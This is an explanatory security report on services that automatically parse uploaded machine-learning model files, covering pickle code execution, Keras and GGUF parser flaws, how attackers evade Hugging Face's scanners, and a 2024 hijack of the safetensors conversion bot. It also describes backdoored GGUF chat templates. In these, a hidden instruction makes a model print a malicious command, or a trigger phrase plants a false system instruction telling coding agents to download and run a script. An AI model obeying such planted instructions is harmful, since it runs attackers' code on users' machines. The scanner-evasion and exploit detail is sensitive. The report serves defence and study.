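# Services that automatically parse untrusted uploaded model files

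## What happens when a service opens a stranger's model file

A model file stores a trained machine-learning model so that another program can open it. Most of the file consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. It often also contains the model's configuration, a template for formatting prompts, and a tokenizer (the table for splitting text into the units the model works on). Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular sites where anyone can publish a model, hosted more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined model sharing in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

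These services use their own software to open files whose contents a stranger controls, often before any person has looked at them. Uploading a file to a hub can trigger a malware scan or a conversion to another format. Inference providers, which run models for others, load a customer's model when the customer clicks a button. Leaderboards download and test submitted models, and research clusters load checkpoints, which are saved model weights that researchers share with each other.

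A parser is code that turns a file's bytes into structures in memory. Loading also builds a usable model from those structures. Some attacks need only parsing, so even a service that just lists a file's contents on a web page is exposed to them. Parsing and loading usually run in a worker, a server process that works through a queue of jobs, such as "scan this upload", one at a time.

### What reading each format can do

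Digregorio and colleagues classify model formats in two ways. First, a self-contained file restores the whole model in one call, while a weights-only file needs the model's structure from somewhere else. Second, code-based formats store program objects directly, while data-based formats describe the model declaratively, for instance in JSON. Users like the convenience of self-contained files. But a file that can restore any model a researcher might have written needs some way to express unusual behaviour, and most of the security problems come from that.

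Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is the clearest example. A pickle file is more like a short program than a table of numbers, because the reader follows its instructions to rebuild an object. Pickle records functions and classes only by name, so the reader imports the module named in the file and fetches the function from it. The file can also specify a function and arguments for rebuilding an object, and unpickling calls that function with those arguments, as Snyk's *Guide to Python pickle* explains. The format does not limit the file to functions that build models, so it can name one that runs a system command. That command runs before the loader returns anything a user could inspect. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

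PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework, saves models with pickle. Its `weights_only` setting uses a restricted reader that accepts tensors (arrays of numbers) and simple types, and refuses to import anything else the file specifies. The file alone then can't restore a model, so somebody has to supply the model's code separately. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this only shifts the problem of trust to the source of that code.

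Hugging Face's safetensors format stores no code. A short JSON header lists each tensor's name, type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow, so reading the file doesn't call any function chosen by the uploader. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in March 2023. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported no high-severity flaws but rated the library's arithmetic and input checking as weak. They also found that the library accepted files with extra data after the last tensor. One file could therefore be a safetensors model to one program and a Keras model to another, and the report includes four examples. A scanner that checks uploads for malicious content can clear such a file as one format while the loader reads it as the other.

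GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models on ordinary hardware, and by related programs. Under the specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, a single file contains everything the program needs. The file begins with the four bytes "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata, a description of each tensor and the weights follow in that order. The parser reads most of the counts, lengths and dimensions from the file as 64-bit integers. The format's second version widened them from 32 bits to support larger models.

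GGUF has no equivalent of pickle's function calls, but it does have a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the layout a particular model expects. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* describes this template as a script in the Jinja templating language. A program must run the script to fill in the template. Parsers written in C or C++ are the other weak point, because those languages do not automatically check that a program stays within the memory it has reserved.

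HDF5 is a general scientific data format. Keras, a deep-learning framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, once used it for whole models and still uses it for weights. The older whole-model files can include Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python code that the loader restores. HDF5 itself also allows a dataset to keep its contents in a different file, and the HDF5 manual chapter *10 Datasets* lists the function for adding an external file among the ordinary ones. This may be convenient for a laboratory with many instrument readings, but on a server it allows a stranger's file to point to a path on the server's own disk.

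Finally, some models need Python code that no standard library includes. Developers store this code in the repository with the weights, and the loader downloads and runs it. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user has to allow this with a setting named `trust_remote_code`. PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from GitHub, routinely runs a repository's model-loading code, and Digregorio and colleagues found no automated scanning there. A safe weight format offers little protection against this code, since a repository can pair a harmless safetensors file with a malicious script. On a service, the operator turns on `trust_remote_code` and may do so once for all future models.

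### Code by design, and features put to other uses

The pickle format lets a file run code when it is loaded, so an attacker doesn't need a bug in the parser. A malicious pickle is still a valid pickle, and a patch that blocked every operation it uses would also reject many legitimate files. The operator can refuse the format, restrict what the loader can do, or load the file somewhere the code can do little damage.

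Keras has tried to restrict what its model loader can run, with poor results. Its newer `.keras` format describes the model in JSON, and a `safe_mode` option blocks Lambda layers that contain code. Digregorio and colleagues found that the JSON could name an ordinary Python function in place of a layer, and that the loader would import and call it even with safe mode on. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, but they then found a way to misuse functions inside Keras itself, including one that switches safe mode off. Until version 3.11.3, the option had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and Keras gave no warning of this. During the last of their exchanges over these problems, Google's security team told them that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". In all, they found six flaws that allowed code execution, in Keras and in Skops, a library for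 sharing models made with scikit-learn. JSON doesn't run code by itself, but a loader that imports and calls whatever the JSON names can let an uploaded file run code.

Other attacks misuse features designed for harmless purposes. An HDF5 file, for example, can refer to data stored in external files. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, Keras followed such references while loading weights. A crafted file could therefore name any file that the process had permission to read, and Keras would copy that file's bytes into the model as weights. The bytes are useless as weights, but they stay intact and can appear in the model's outputs, or in a new copy if someone saves the model again. So a service that converts models and publishes the results could publish its own secrets. Keras's safe mode didn't prevent this, because it governs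 the rebuilding of objects, not the reading of weights.

The first fix did not cover HDF5's virtual datasets, which assemble their contents from other HDF5 files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a model could still use them to pull in outside data. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12480* lists 3.12.2 and 3.14.1 as the fixed versions.

Template injection works in a similar way. Jinja templates have loops and conditions and can look up attributes of objects the program passes to them. In Python, a chain of such lookups can lead from a harmless object to functions that open files or run commands. One of the Skops flaws used such a chain. A program that fills in a stranger's chat template without a restricted environment will run the stranger's instructions, even though the file contains no pickle and nothing is wrong with its weights.

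### An overflow, worked through

Memory corruption is different again, because here the parser does something that nobody intended. It usually begins with a number.

A 64-bit unsigned integer can take 2^64 values, from 0 to 2^64 − 1. When a multiplication goes past the top, the result wraps round and starts again from zero, as a car's odometer does. Suppose that a file declares a tensor with 2^62 + 8 elements of four bytes each. The parser has to know how much memory to reserve, so it multiplies:

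(2^62 + 8) × 4 = 2^64 + 32

In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^64 + 32 wraps around to 32. The parser then allocates 32 bytes without an error, because a valid tensor of eight four-byte elements would need the same amount.

Next the parser copies the tensor's data out of the file. If it takes the length of that copy from a different number, such as the amount of data that actually follows in the file, it may copy several hundred bytes. The first 32 fit in the memory set aside for them. The rest overwrite whatever is next in memory with bytes the attacker put in the file.

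The effect depends on what the adjacent memory holds, which may be lengths the program will rely on later or addresses of functions it will call. Careless overwriting crashes the process, but an attacker who overwrites carefully can replace one of those addresses and make the program continue from a location they chose. A related bug reads past the end of the reserved memory instead of writing there, and it can leak whatever the process had stored nearby, including passwords.

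A parser can prevent this by checking, before it multiplies, that the count is no larger than (2^64 − 1) / 4, and then that the file contains as much data as it declares. Programmers fairly often forget one of these checks. *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), a report by Cisco's security group Talos, describes a case in llama.cpp. The parser multiplied the number of tensors in a GGUF file by 88, the size in bytes of the record it keeps for each one. When the product wrapped, the program reserved too few records, but the loop that filled them still used the original count and wrote past the end of the reserved memory. The developers fixed the bug in January 2024, the day Talos contacted them.

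Similar bugs kept appearing. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), published in March 2026, describes another overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. It let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the reserved memory, and it bypassed the fix for a similar 2025 bug in the same source file. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), from the same month, describes a bug in the function that calculates how much memory a tensor needs. The function could return 4 megabytes when the true answer was in exabytes. These repeated bugs suggest that operators should expect more and not assume the latest version is free of them.

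The outcome depends a good deal on the programming language. Dahlgren and colleagues found the same unchecked multiplication in the safetensors library, which is written in Rust. Rust checks each array access while the program runs, so the crafted file caused a panic (a controlled stop) rather than a stray write. A panic can still take a worker out of service, but it does not give the uploader access to the system.

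### Why a service has more to lose than a laptop

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists the 4-megabyte bug with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is local and that a user has to take part. These fit a laptop well enough, since somebody must find, download and open the file, and a crash may make that person suspicious. But when a service parses uploads automatically, anyone with an account can start the attack from anywhere just by uploading the file, so the published score understates the danger for such a service.

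The worker process that opens the file also commonly holds credentials, because it has to fetch uploads from storage and write its results back. It may be near the data of other tenants, the customers who share the service's machines. An attacker who takes over a shared worker may therefore get cross-tenant access, meaning access to other customers' data, rather than only the one person's files they would get from a laptop.

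Operators often run such jobs in a container, a packaged process with its own view of files and network. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel bug or a careless setting can let an attacker escape. gVisor and microVMs add more barriers. An attacker may not need to escape if code inside the container can reach the cloud network's metadata service, an address from which a machine can obtain its own credentials. The code can then use those credentials to act as the whole machine. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online book *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, describes this attack and Amazon's remedy, a limit on how many network hops a request to the metadata service may make.

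An attacker can also use a service's permissions without running any code. Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. The Keras weight loader was a confused deputy because it had permission to read the server's disk, and an uploader without that permission could craft a file that specified which path it would read.

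The same chapter argues that on a managed AI platform, what matters is what an attacker's code can reach, rather than whether it can run, because "executing the customer's model is the product". This seems right for providers that accept pickles or whole containers from their customers. It fits a scanner or a file viewer less well. Those programs have no reason to run anything from the file, so an attacker who can run code through a parser bug has gained an ability that the service never offered.

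Then there is repetition. Operating systems place a program's memory at partly random addresses, so a memory exploit often has to guess. Take an exploit that works once in 256 tries, as it would if it had to guess a single byte. Against a laptop whose owner opens the file once, the chance of success is about 0.4%. Against a service the attacker can upload the file again. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* uploads is

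1 − (255/256)^*n*

For 1,000 uploads this comes to about 98%. The odds pass one half at the 178th.

The calculation depends on conditions that an operator can change. The worker has to restart after each crash. Most job systems restart it automatically so that one broken file doesn't stop the queue. The calculation also assumes that nobody acts on the crashes, which is plausible on a busy hub, where accidentally damaged uploads crash parsers too. If the operator suspends an account after 20 crashes, the chance of success from that account drops to about 7.5%, though a patient attacker can open more accounts.

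The assumption most likely to fail is that attempts are independent, and the true chance of success could be lower or higher than 98% as a result. If the exploit fails because it targets the wrong software version, a thousand uploads are no better than one. If the worker restarts with the same memory layout each time, the attacker can rule out wrong guesses and needs at most 256 tries. The 98% figure is best read as a warning against dismissing exploits that look unreliable. A developer who sees one fail 50 times in a row on a laptop has learned little about how likely it is to succeed against a server.

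How much any of this matters in practice varies enormously from one service to another. The same four questions bring out the differences:

1. What triggers the parsing? It may be the upload itself, a customer's decision to deploy a model, or a command that a researcher types. The fewer people who have to act, the more often an attacker can try.
2. What parses the file? The answer should include the program, its version and its settings, because a single upload may pass through a scanner, a converter and a loader that read it differently.
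3. What can the process reach? Credentials, the metadata service, internal networks and other tenants' files all count, whether or not the job needs them.
4. What contains it? There may be a container, a virtual machine, a network rule or an account with few permissions between the parser and everything else, and sometimes there is only the parser's own checking of its input.

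## How Hugging Face scans uploaded models, and what gets past

Hugging Face Hub parses model files automatically when users upload them. It keeps each model in a repository with a version history, and every change a user pushes, called a commit, starts a round of scans.

### What each scanner reads

Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes three scanners that the company runs itself. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco, checks files of every kind for signatures of known malware. PickleScan searches pickle files for functions that could do harm. TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders left in files by mistake. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that TruffleHog checks whether a key still works with the service that issued it, and that Hugging Face then emails the uploader.

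It is unclear how much ClamAV helps against malicious models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits. Cisco later announced that ClamAV could detect dangerous pickles in common model files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`. But when Singapore researchers tried four kinds of malicious pickle on the Hub in 2026, ClamAV flagged none of them, even though one called a system command by name.

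Three outside companies add their own verdicts. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, compares model files with a list of defined threats, each tied to a particular framework or format. When JFrog's scanner finds code in a model, it parses the code and tries to determine whether it is harmful, because code inside model weights is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. VirusTotal, the most recent addition, collects the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that the Hub would show its results beside each file, with a link to the public report.

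Digregorio and colleagues found that the Hub combines the scanners' verdicts by taking the worst one, so a single "Unsafe" verdict is enough to mark the file "Unsafe".

Hugging Face labels a file that fails a scan but does not block it. Its *Malware Scanning* page describes a warning on the repository and advice to the owner to remove the file, but the owner may be the attacker. The security firm Checkmarx pointed out in 2024 that users could still download and load flagged files. For more than two years, Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* has held a pickle that imports Python's `exec` function, under a notice that one file was "scanned as unsafe". Staff do take models down by hand, and in 2026 they removed one within two days of a researcher's report.

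The warning works only if somebody reads it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes it as "a little tag" for people browsing the Hub. A leaderboard or an inference provider that downloads a model by name doesn't need to open the web page where the tag appears. The scans don't protect such a service unless its operator has written a check for the scan result.

A missing label is also ambiguous. According to Hugging Face, a file with neither a good nor a bad badge may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have ended in an error. An attacker can cause such an error on purpose.

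### Reading a pickle without running it

A static scanner examines a file without running it. This is fairly easy with pickle, because Python's standard library includes a tool that lists a pickle's instructions without executing them. The scanner collects the name of every function the file would import from that list and compares the names with its own lists.

Hugging Face shows the collected import names next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

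It is difficult to decide what belongs on the lists. A blocklist names the functions that a file may not use, such as `exec`, and allows everything else. An allowlist names the functions that a file may use and blocks everything else. Allowlists are safer in principle, but machine-learning libraries use thousands of functions and keep adding more. PickleBall, a research tool that generates a separate allowlist for each library, blocked all 84 malicious models in its own test set. It also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones, about a fifth, and a hub that did the same would soon get complaints from users.

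Hugging Face uses both an allowlist and a denylist, and leaves users to judge any function that is on neither. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this asks too much of users. Harmless models often import unlisted functions, so users get used to the warnings, and many dangerous functions have innocuous names.

Liu and colleagues also measured how incomplete the blocklists are. Popular libraries contain many functions, known to security researchers as gadgets, that eventually pass their arguments to a dangerous function such as `exec`. A pickle can call a gadget to get the same result as calling `exec` without the forbidden name appearing in the file. The researchers wrote a program to search for gadgets in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, three packages that many machine-learning users already have installed. They then used a language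 model, DeepSeek-V3, to try to write a working exploit for each candidate. It produced 108, of which 104 worked when the researchers checked them by hand. Manual additions brought the total to 133.

They tested all 133 against four scanners: the open-source tools PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own pickle scan, and Protect AI's online service. Protect AI's service did best but still missed 89%, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

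Scanner developers have since extended their lists, though it is unclear how much this has helped. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tried 15 of the techniques on newer versions, and PickleScan caught 11. But those 15 included some of the most obvious functions, such as `exec`. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested 57 models built with the same gadget method, and PickleScan caught only seven. Attackers can download the open-source scanners and test a file before uploading it, so they need to find only one function that the lists have missed.

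### When the scanner and the loader disagree

Even a perfect list is useless if the scanner never reaches the pickle. The scanner and the loader are separate programs, usually by different developers, and they can read the same bytes differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) states that PickleScan has to interpret every file exactly as PyTorch would.

It is hard to make a scanner read files the way a loader does. Users expect a framework to open old files, compressed files and files with small faults, so its developers add code for each case. The scanner's developers then have to reproduce all of that behaviour, including the undocumented parts.

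JFrog found three flaws in PickleScan, two of which arose because the scanner and PyTorch handled files differently. In one, the scanner chose how to read a file from its name, whereas PyTorch used its contents. In the other, the scanner stopped when an archive had an integrity error, but PyTorch ignored the error. The third flaw was in the blocklist, which matched certain module names too literally, so a dangerous import got a milder warning than it deserved. JFrog rated all three 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It reported them in June 2025, and the developer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), the public record for the first flaw, appeared two weeks later, and JFrog published its full account in December. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in calling PickleScan a "single point of failure", but the flaws were real and the developer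 accepted them.

Liu and colleagues looked for such disagreements systematically by tracing how five frameworks can get from an ordinary "load this model" command to a pickle. A framework may find the pickle directly in the file, or it may first have to unpack an archive, decompress data, or do both. They found 22 routes and put an obviously malicious pickle at the end of each, so that a scanner that reached it would almost certainly recognise it. Nineteen of the routes got past all four scanners. Protect AI, the best of the four, handled the other three, though not all of them completely.

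Liu and colleagues also attacked the scanners' error handling. A scanner that cannot parse part of a file raises an error and may then stop scanning. If the loader tolerates the part that caused the error, the malicious pickle still runs. The researchers found nine ways to cause this, six of them in a standard Python component that the scanners used to read ZIP archives. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.

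A scanner would stop all of these seven if it marked a file unsafe whenever the scan failed. JFrog recommends that organisations do this and remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. The rule would be awkward for a public hub, where people constantly upload damaged and unfinished files. It is easier for an inference provider or a research cluster, which can decline to load the file.

The responses to Liu and colleagues' reports show why the disagreements persist. Protect AI upgraded its scanner and paid them $6,000. The Keras developers closed one route. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that the route in their program was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in its NeMo toolkit but put off closing the other for a year because it could not do so "without rendering the application unusable". When Ali and Case tested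 four static scanners in 2026, all four still missed the malicious pickle in each of five compressed files made with Joblib, a common Python library for saving objects.

### Testing the Hub's own labels

Most of these tests ran on the researchers' own machines, but Digregorio and colleagues uploaded exploits to the Hub itself after asking Hugging Face for permission. The exploits used the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. They uploaded the files several weeks after details of the flaws became public and did not disguise them. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer (the kind that carries Python code), a malicious one, or none.

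The Hub labelled three of the six exploits "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no final label because JFrog's scan of it stayed in the queue, even after the file was uploaded again.

The two "Safe" labels are the worst result. Both files were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced and promotes as a secure way to share models, but none of the scanners could read it. Protect AI reported "No issue" and JFrog reported "not a model". Based on these results, the Hub labeled the files "Safe", when a label such as "not checked" would have been accurate.

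With Keras files, the Hub instead raised false alarms. It labelled both harmless and malicious Lambda layers "Unsafe", so its verdict depended mostly on whether a Lambda layer was present rather than on what the layer did. Protect AI marked the harmless layer as suspicious and missed the malicious one in the newer Keras format. Taking the worst verdict did allow the Hub to catch one exploit that only Protect AI recognised. Protect AI had added a rule for that type of attack after the flaw became public.

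The test covered only eleven files, and the scanners have changed since then, but it used the real pipeline and the label that users see and rely on. In a survey that Digregorio and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with scanners.

*ShadowPickle*, from July 2026, tested a different weakness. An allowlist approves functions by name, and a pickle contains only a function's name, not its code. If someone has replaced the function on the victim's machine with a tampered version, a pickle that uses only approved names can still run an attacker's code. Pradhan and colleagues built this attack and two related ones, in which the pickle calls an unfamiliar outside package or a code file supplied with the model. They put each attack into 1,000 ordinary models, then ran the 3,000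 infected files and 3,000 clean ones through five open-source tools.

PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the infected files. PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` reader stopped every model that used the two related attacks but only 39 of the 1,000 that used the replaced function. ModelTracer, which runs a model and monitors its behavior, caught 821 of those 1,000. Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, caught every infected file but also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 clean models. The paper reports that the replaced-function attack evaded detection 63% of the time, averaged over the five tools. Without Fickling, which flagged nearly every file, the average would be about 79%.

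An example of the replaced-function attack passed all five scanners on the Hub. Hugging Face's pickle scan marked the other two examples as suspicious because they used names outside its allowlist, but both passed the other four scanners.

The attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package, which already puts the attacker's code on the machine. The pickle mainly helps to hide what happens next. The attack is therefore a greater danger to a researcher who follows a repository's instructions than to a conversion service with a fixed set of packages. A service that automatically installs whatever packages a repository lists would be exposed, but it would have a serious problem even without any pickle.

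### Watching what a model does

Instead of relying on names, a scanner can load the model and observe what it does. Ali and Case built ModelShield to do this. It marks when a framework starts loading or running the model, then uses a monitoring facility in the Linux kernel to record every request the process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network address or starting a program. It also tracks any processes the model starts, which lets it separate the model's behaviour from the framework's ordinary activity.

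ModelShield then compares the record with 195 patterns, each a sequence of steps. It reports a theft if the process reads a password file, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as many bytes as it read. Reading the file alone doesn't raise an alarm, since harmless software sometimes reads odd files. ModelShield also gives the model made-up input, because some malicious code runs only when the model does. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found, 19 did their harm only at that stage.

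Those 41 came from a scan of 105,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, a rate of about one in 2,560. The same scan found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. Its author presented it as a language model with some 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes. The author had packed the pickle in an old PyTorch archive format, one of the 22 routes that Liu and colleagues described. The model stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times without a warning from any of the Hub's scanners.

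By 19 August the continuing scan had covered 224,164 models and turned up 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware.

Ali and Case also compared ModelShield with four static scanners, using the PickleBall test set and their own 41 finds.

| Tool | Caught, of 84 known malicious models | False alarms, of 252 harmless models | Caught, of ModelShield's 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
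| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

The last column overstates ModelShield's performance, because the 41 models are by definition the ones it found. The first column may understate it. Of the 37 models ModelShield missed, 23 ran and did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Nine needed Windows or a missing package, four were broken or incomplete, and one was in the set by mistake. A pickle that prints "hello" may or may not count as malicious, depending on what the scanner is meant to catch, but it does prove that the uploader could have run something worse.

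In a smaller test, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models and checked every alarm by hand. At least one scanner raised an alarm on 565 models, of which eight (about 1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

The low figure is partly due to crude scanners and partly to how rare malicious models are. When they are this rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. A much better scanner that caught all eight and wrongly flagged just one harmless model in a thousand would still raise about ten false alarms on the same 10,000 models, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

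The Hub therefore has good reason to label files rather than delete them. Deleting everything the four scanners flagged would have removed about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. The 1.4% doesn't measure the accuracy of the Hub's own labels, because the Hub uses a different mix of scanners and Ali and Case counted an alarm from any of the four. It is still a reason for caution about large totals of flagged models. Digregorio and colleagues note that Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but that total is weak evidence of how many were malware.

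### Malware that the loader never runs

Both kinds of scanner look for harm that happens when somebody loads or runs a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes attacks in which the loader works correctly. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. That figure counts downloads, so the number of people affected is probably smaller than the title suggests.

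The larger campaign hid a Windows remote-control program in the unused space after the model's last tensor. Programs that load GGUF files never read that far, so the model worked normally. Days after the upload, the attacker added a hidden instruction to the chat template that made the model start each answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack the hidden program. The second campaign targeted coding agents, which are language models with permission to run commands. When a certain phrase appeared in a conversation, the chat template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script.

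A pickle scanner has nothing to look for in such a file, and ModelShield would have little to observe, because the harmful step happens later on somebody else's computer. An antivirus program might recognise the hidden Windows program, but in one of the two files the attacker had compressed it, removing the patterns that such programs search for. Düzgün released a free tool that checks the template and the leftover space, and can rebuild the file without them. The safetensors loader now refuses files with leftover data, which the version that Trail of Bits audited did not.

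Düzgün's five in 3.27 million and ModelShield's 41 in 105,000 come from scans that barely overlap, so the lower rate doesn't show that malicious models are rarer than Ali and Case found. Düzgün counted two tricks in one format, GGUF, across every repository on the Hub, most of which may hold no GGUF files. Ali and Case counted harmful behaviour in recent uploads, and nearly all the models they tested were in PyTorch formats.

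### What cheap scanning is good for

PickleScan is still worth running as a first pass, even though there are many ways around the scanners. In the table above, it caught 79 of the 84 known malicious models, and half of its scans took 0.07 seconds or less. ModelShield's median scan took 12.3 seconds. One copy of ModelShield gets through about 4,850 models a day and would need almost two years to scan the whole Hub once, though an operator could run many copies.

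Many attackers are also less careful than the researchers who write papers about evasion. The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on the Hub and criticised PickleScan's blocklist. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes the company calling the blocklist "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. That criticism is fair if a blocklist is the only defence, but a blocklist still makes attackers do some work and stops those who copy an old exploit unchanged. Ali and Case recommend running both static and dynamic scanners, since a static scanner can find malicious code that doesn't run during a test.

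Scanning can't show that a file is safe to parse. Neither static scanning nor behavioural detection helps much with memory-corruption bugs. A static pickle scanner does not check for an impossible tensor size in a GGUF header, and Ali and Case acknowledge that a file built to exploit a native parser may crash the process without producing any recognisable behaviour.

### The scanner as a target

Scanners also parse untrusted files, and on the Hub they are among the first programs to open an uploaded file. ClamAV is the most exposed because it reads every file in a repository, parses dozens of formats unrelated to machine learning, and is written mostly in C, which leaves it open to memory corruption.

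In June 2025 Cisco fixed CVE-2025-20260, an overflow in ClamAV's PDF parser that could crash the scanner or let a crafted PDF run code on the machine. The bug affected only installations set to scan files of about a gigabyte or more, well above the default limit. But model files are often that large, so a hub that wants ClamAV to scan them in full has a reason to raise the limit.

None of the studies above reports a break-in at a hub through its scanner. Liu and colleagues made scanners fail with ordinary Python errors, which let a file through unexamined but gave the uploader no control over the scanning machine. An overflow in ClamAV could be much worse, depending on what the scanning worker can reach. Hugging Face's documentation of its malware and pickle scans does not describe how the company isolates them. Its secret scanning seems to need internet access, because checking whether a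 key works means contacting the company that issued it.

Behavioural scanners increase this risk because they deliberately run the uploader's code. ModelShield loads each model in a separate process with limits on memory and computing time, but that process shares a kernel with the monitor, and Ali and Case assume that the attacker cannot take over the kernel. They ran their scans in isolated virtual machines that held no sensitive data. A hub that adopted the method would need the same precautions, because anyone with an account could run code on its scanning machines.

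## The safetensors conversion bot on Hugging Face, 2024

Besides scanning files and labeling the dangerous ones, Hugging Face runs a service that offers replacements for PyTorch models saved as pickles. It copies a model's weights into a safetensors file, which can't hold code, and proposes the new file to the model's owner.

The service is a Space, a small web application hosted on Hugging Face's servers. A user enters the name of a repository. The Space downloads the weights, converts them and uses an account called SFconvertbot to open a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or reject. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends the Space as the easiest way to convert a model. Anyone can make the bot open a pull request on any public model on the Hub, including models they don't own.

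### Opening a file unsafely to make it safe

The converter had to load a pickle file to copy the weights out of it. In early 2024 it did so using PyTorch's ordinary loading function without restrictions, so it ran any code the file contained.

Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* sent users who wanted a model without safetensors weights to the conversion Space. It said that if the file was bad, "it's Huggingface hub that will get issues, not your own computer", and that the company was equipped to deal with that. This was sensible advice, since a container in a data centre is a better place to open a suspicious file than somebody's laptop, but it also meant that the service attracted the files people trusted least.

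In their 2023 Trail of Bits audit of safetensors, Dahlgren and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could upload a crafted PyTorch model and run code on the Hub when the conversion script converted it. They rated the attack's difficulty as low but its severity as "undetermined", because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the Hub or what protections surrounded it. They recommended adding a warning to the documentation in the short term, and either using PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` reader or removing the script in the long term.

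Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. Their decision was fair for a tool that people run by hand, but the changes did not protect the Space, whose web application called the conversion function directly, bypassing the prompt. In the prompt, Hugging Face suggested that anyone who did not trust a file use the hosted Space instead.

### HiddenLayer's demonstration

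In February 2024 HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, showed how an attacker could use a crafted model against the service. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes the attack from the first experiment onwards.

HiddenLayer's researchers added code that printed "hi" to AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and tested it on their own copy of the converter. The code ran, but the conversion failed because the converter compares the sizes of the old and new files and stops if they differ by more than 1%. The added code ran before this check, so the researchers used it to replace the check in the running program's memory with an unrelated function that raised no error. The conversion then succeeded, first on their copy and then on Hugging Face's live service, which opened a pull request as usual.

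The size check was meant to catch faulty conversions, not attacks. A security check in the same place would have failed too, because code already running in the process could replace it. That code could also replace the converter's other check, which reloads the output and compares every tensor with the original.

HiddenLayer then looked for the bot's token, the secret string that lets a program act as an account. The converter opened its pull requests from inside the same container, so the token had to be there, and the source code showed that any code in the process could read it. HiddenLayer did not take the token, so it only inferred from the source code that it could have read it, but the inference seems safe. It did test whether data could leave the container by having a model send a web request from the live service to an outside address, and the request arrived.

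With the token, an attacker could have sent proposals to any public repository under SFconvertbot's name, from any computer, without using the converter again.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the service restarted between conversions. If it didn't, one malicious model could compromise every later user's conversions. On their own Space, built with the same web toolkit, they replaced a function in the running application, and the replacement was still there after they refreshed the page. On the real converter, an attacker would have replaced the function that saves the finished file.

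This part of the evidence is weaker because it comes from a stand-in. *Malice in Chains*, the conference slides by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, describes persistence only as "possible". But the code of Hugging Face's web application, *Convert any model to Safetensors and open a PR*, makes it likely, because the application imports the conversion code when it starts and then calls it for one user after another.

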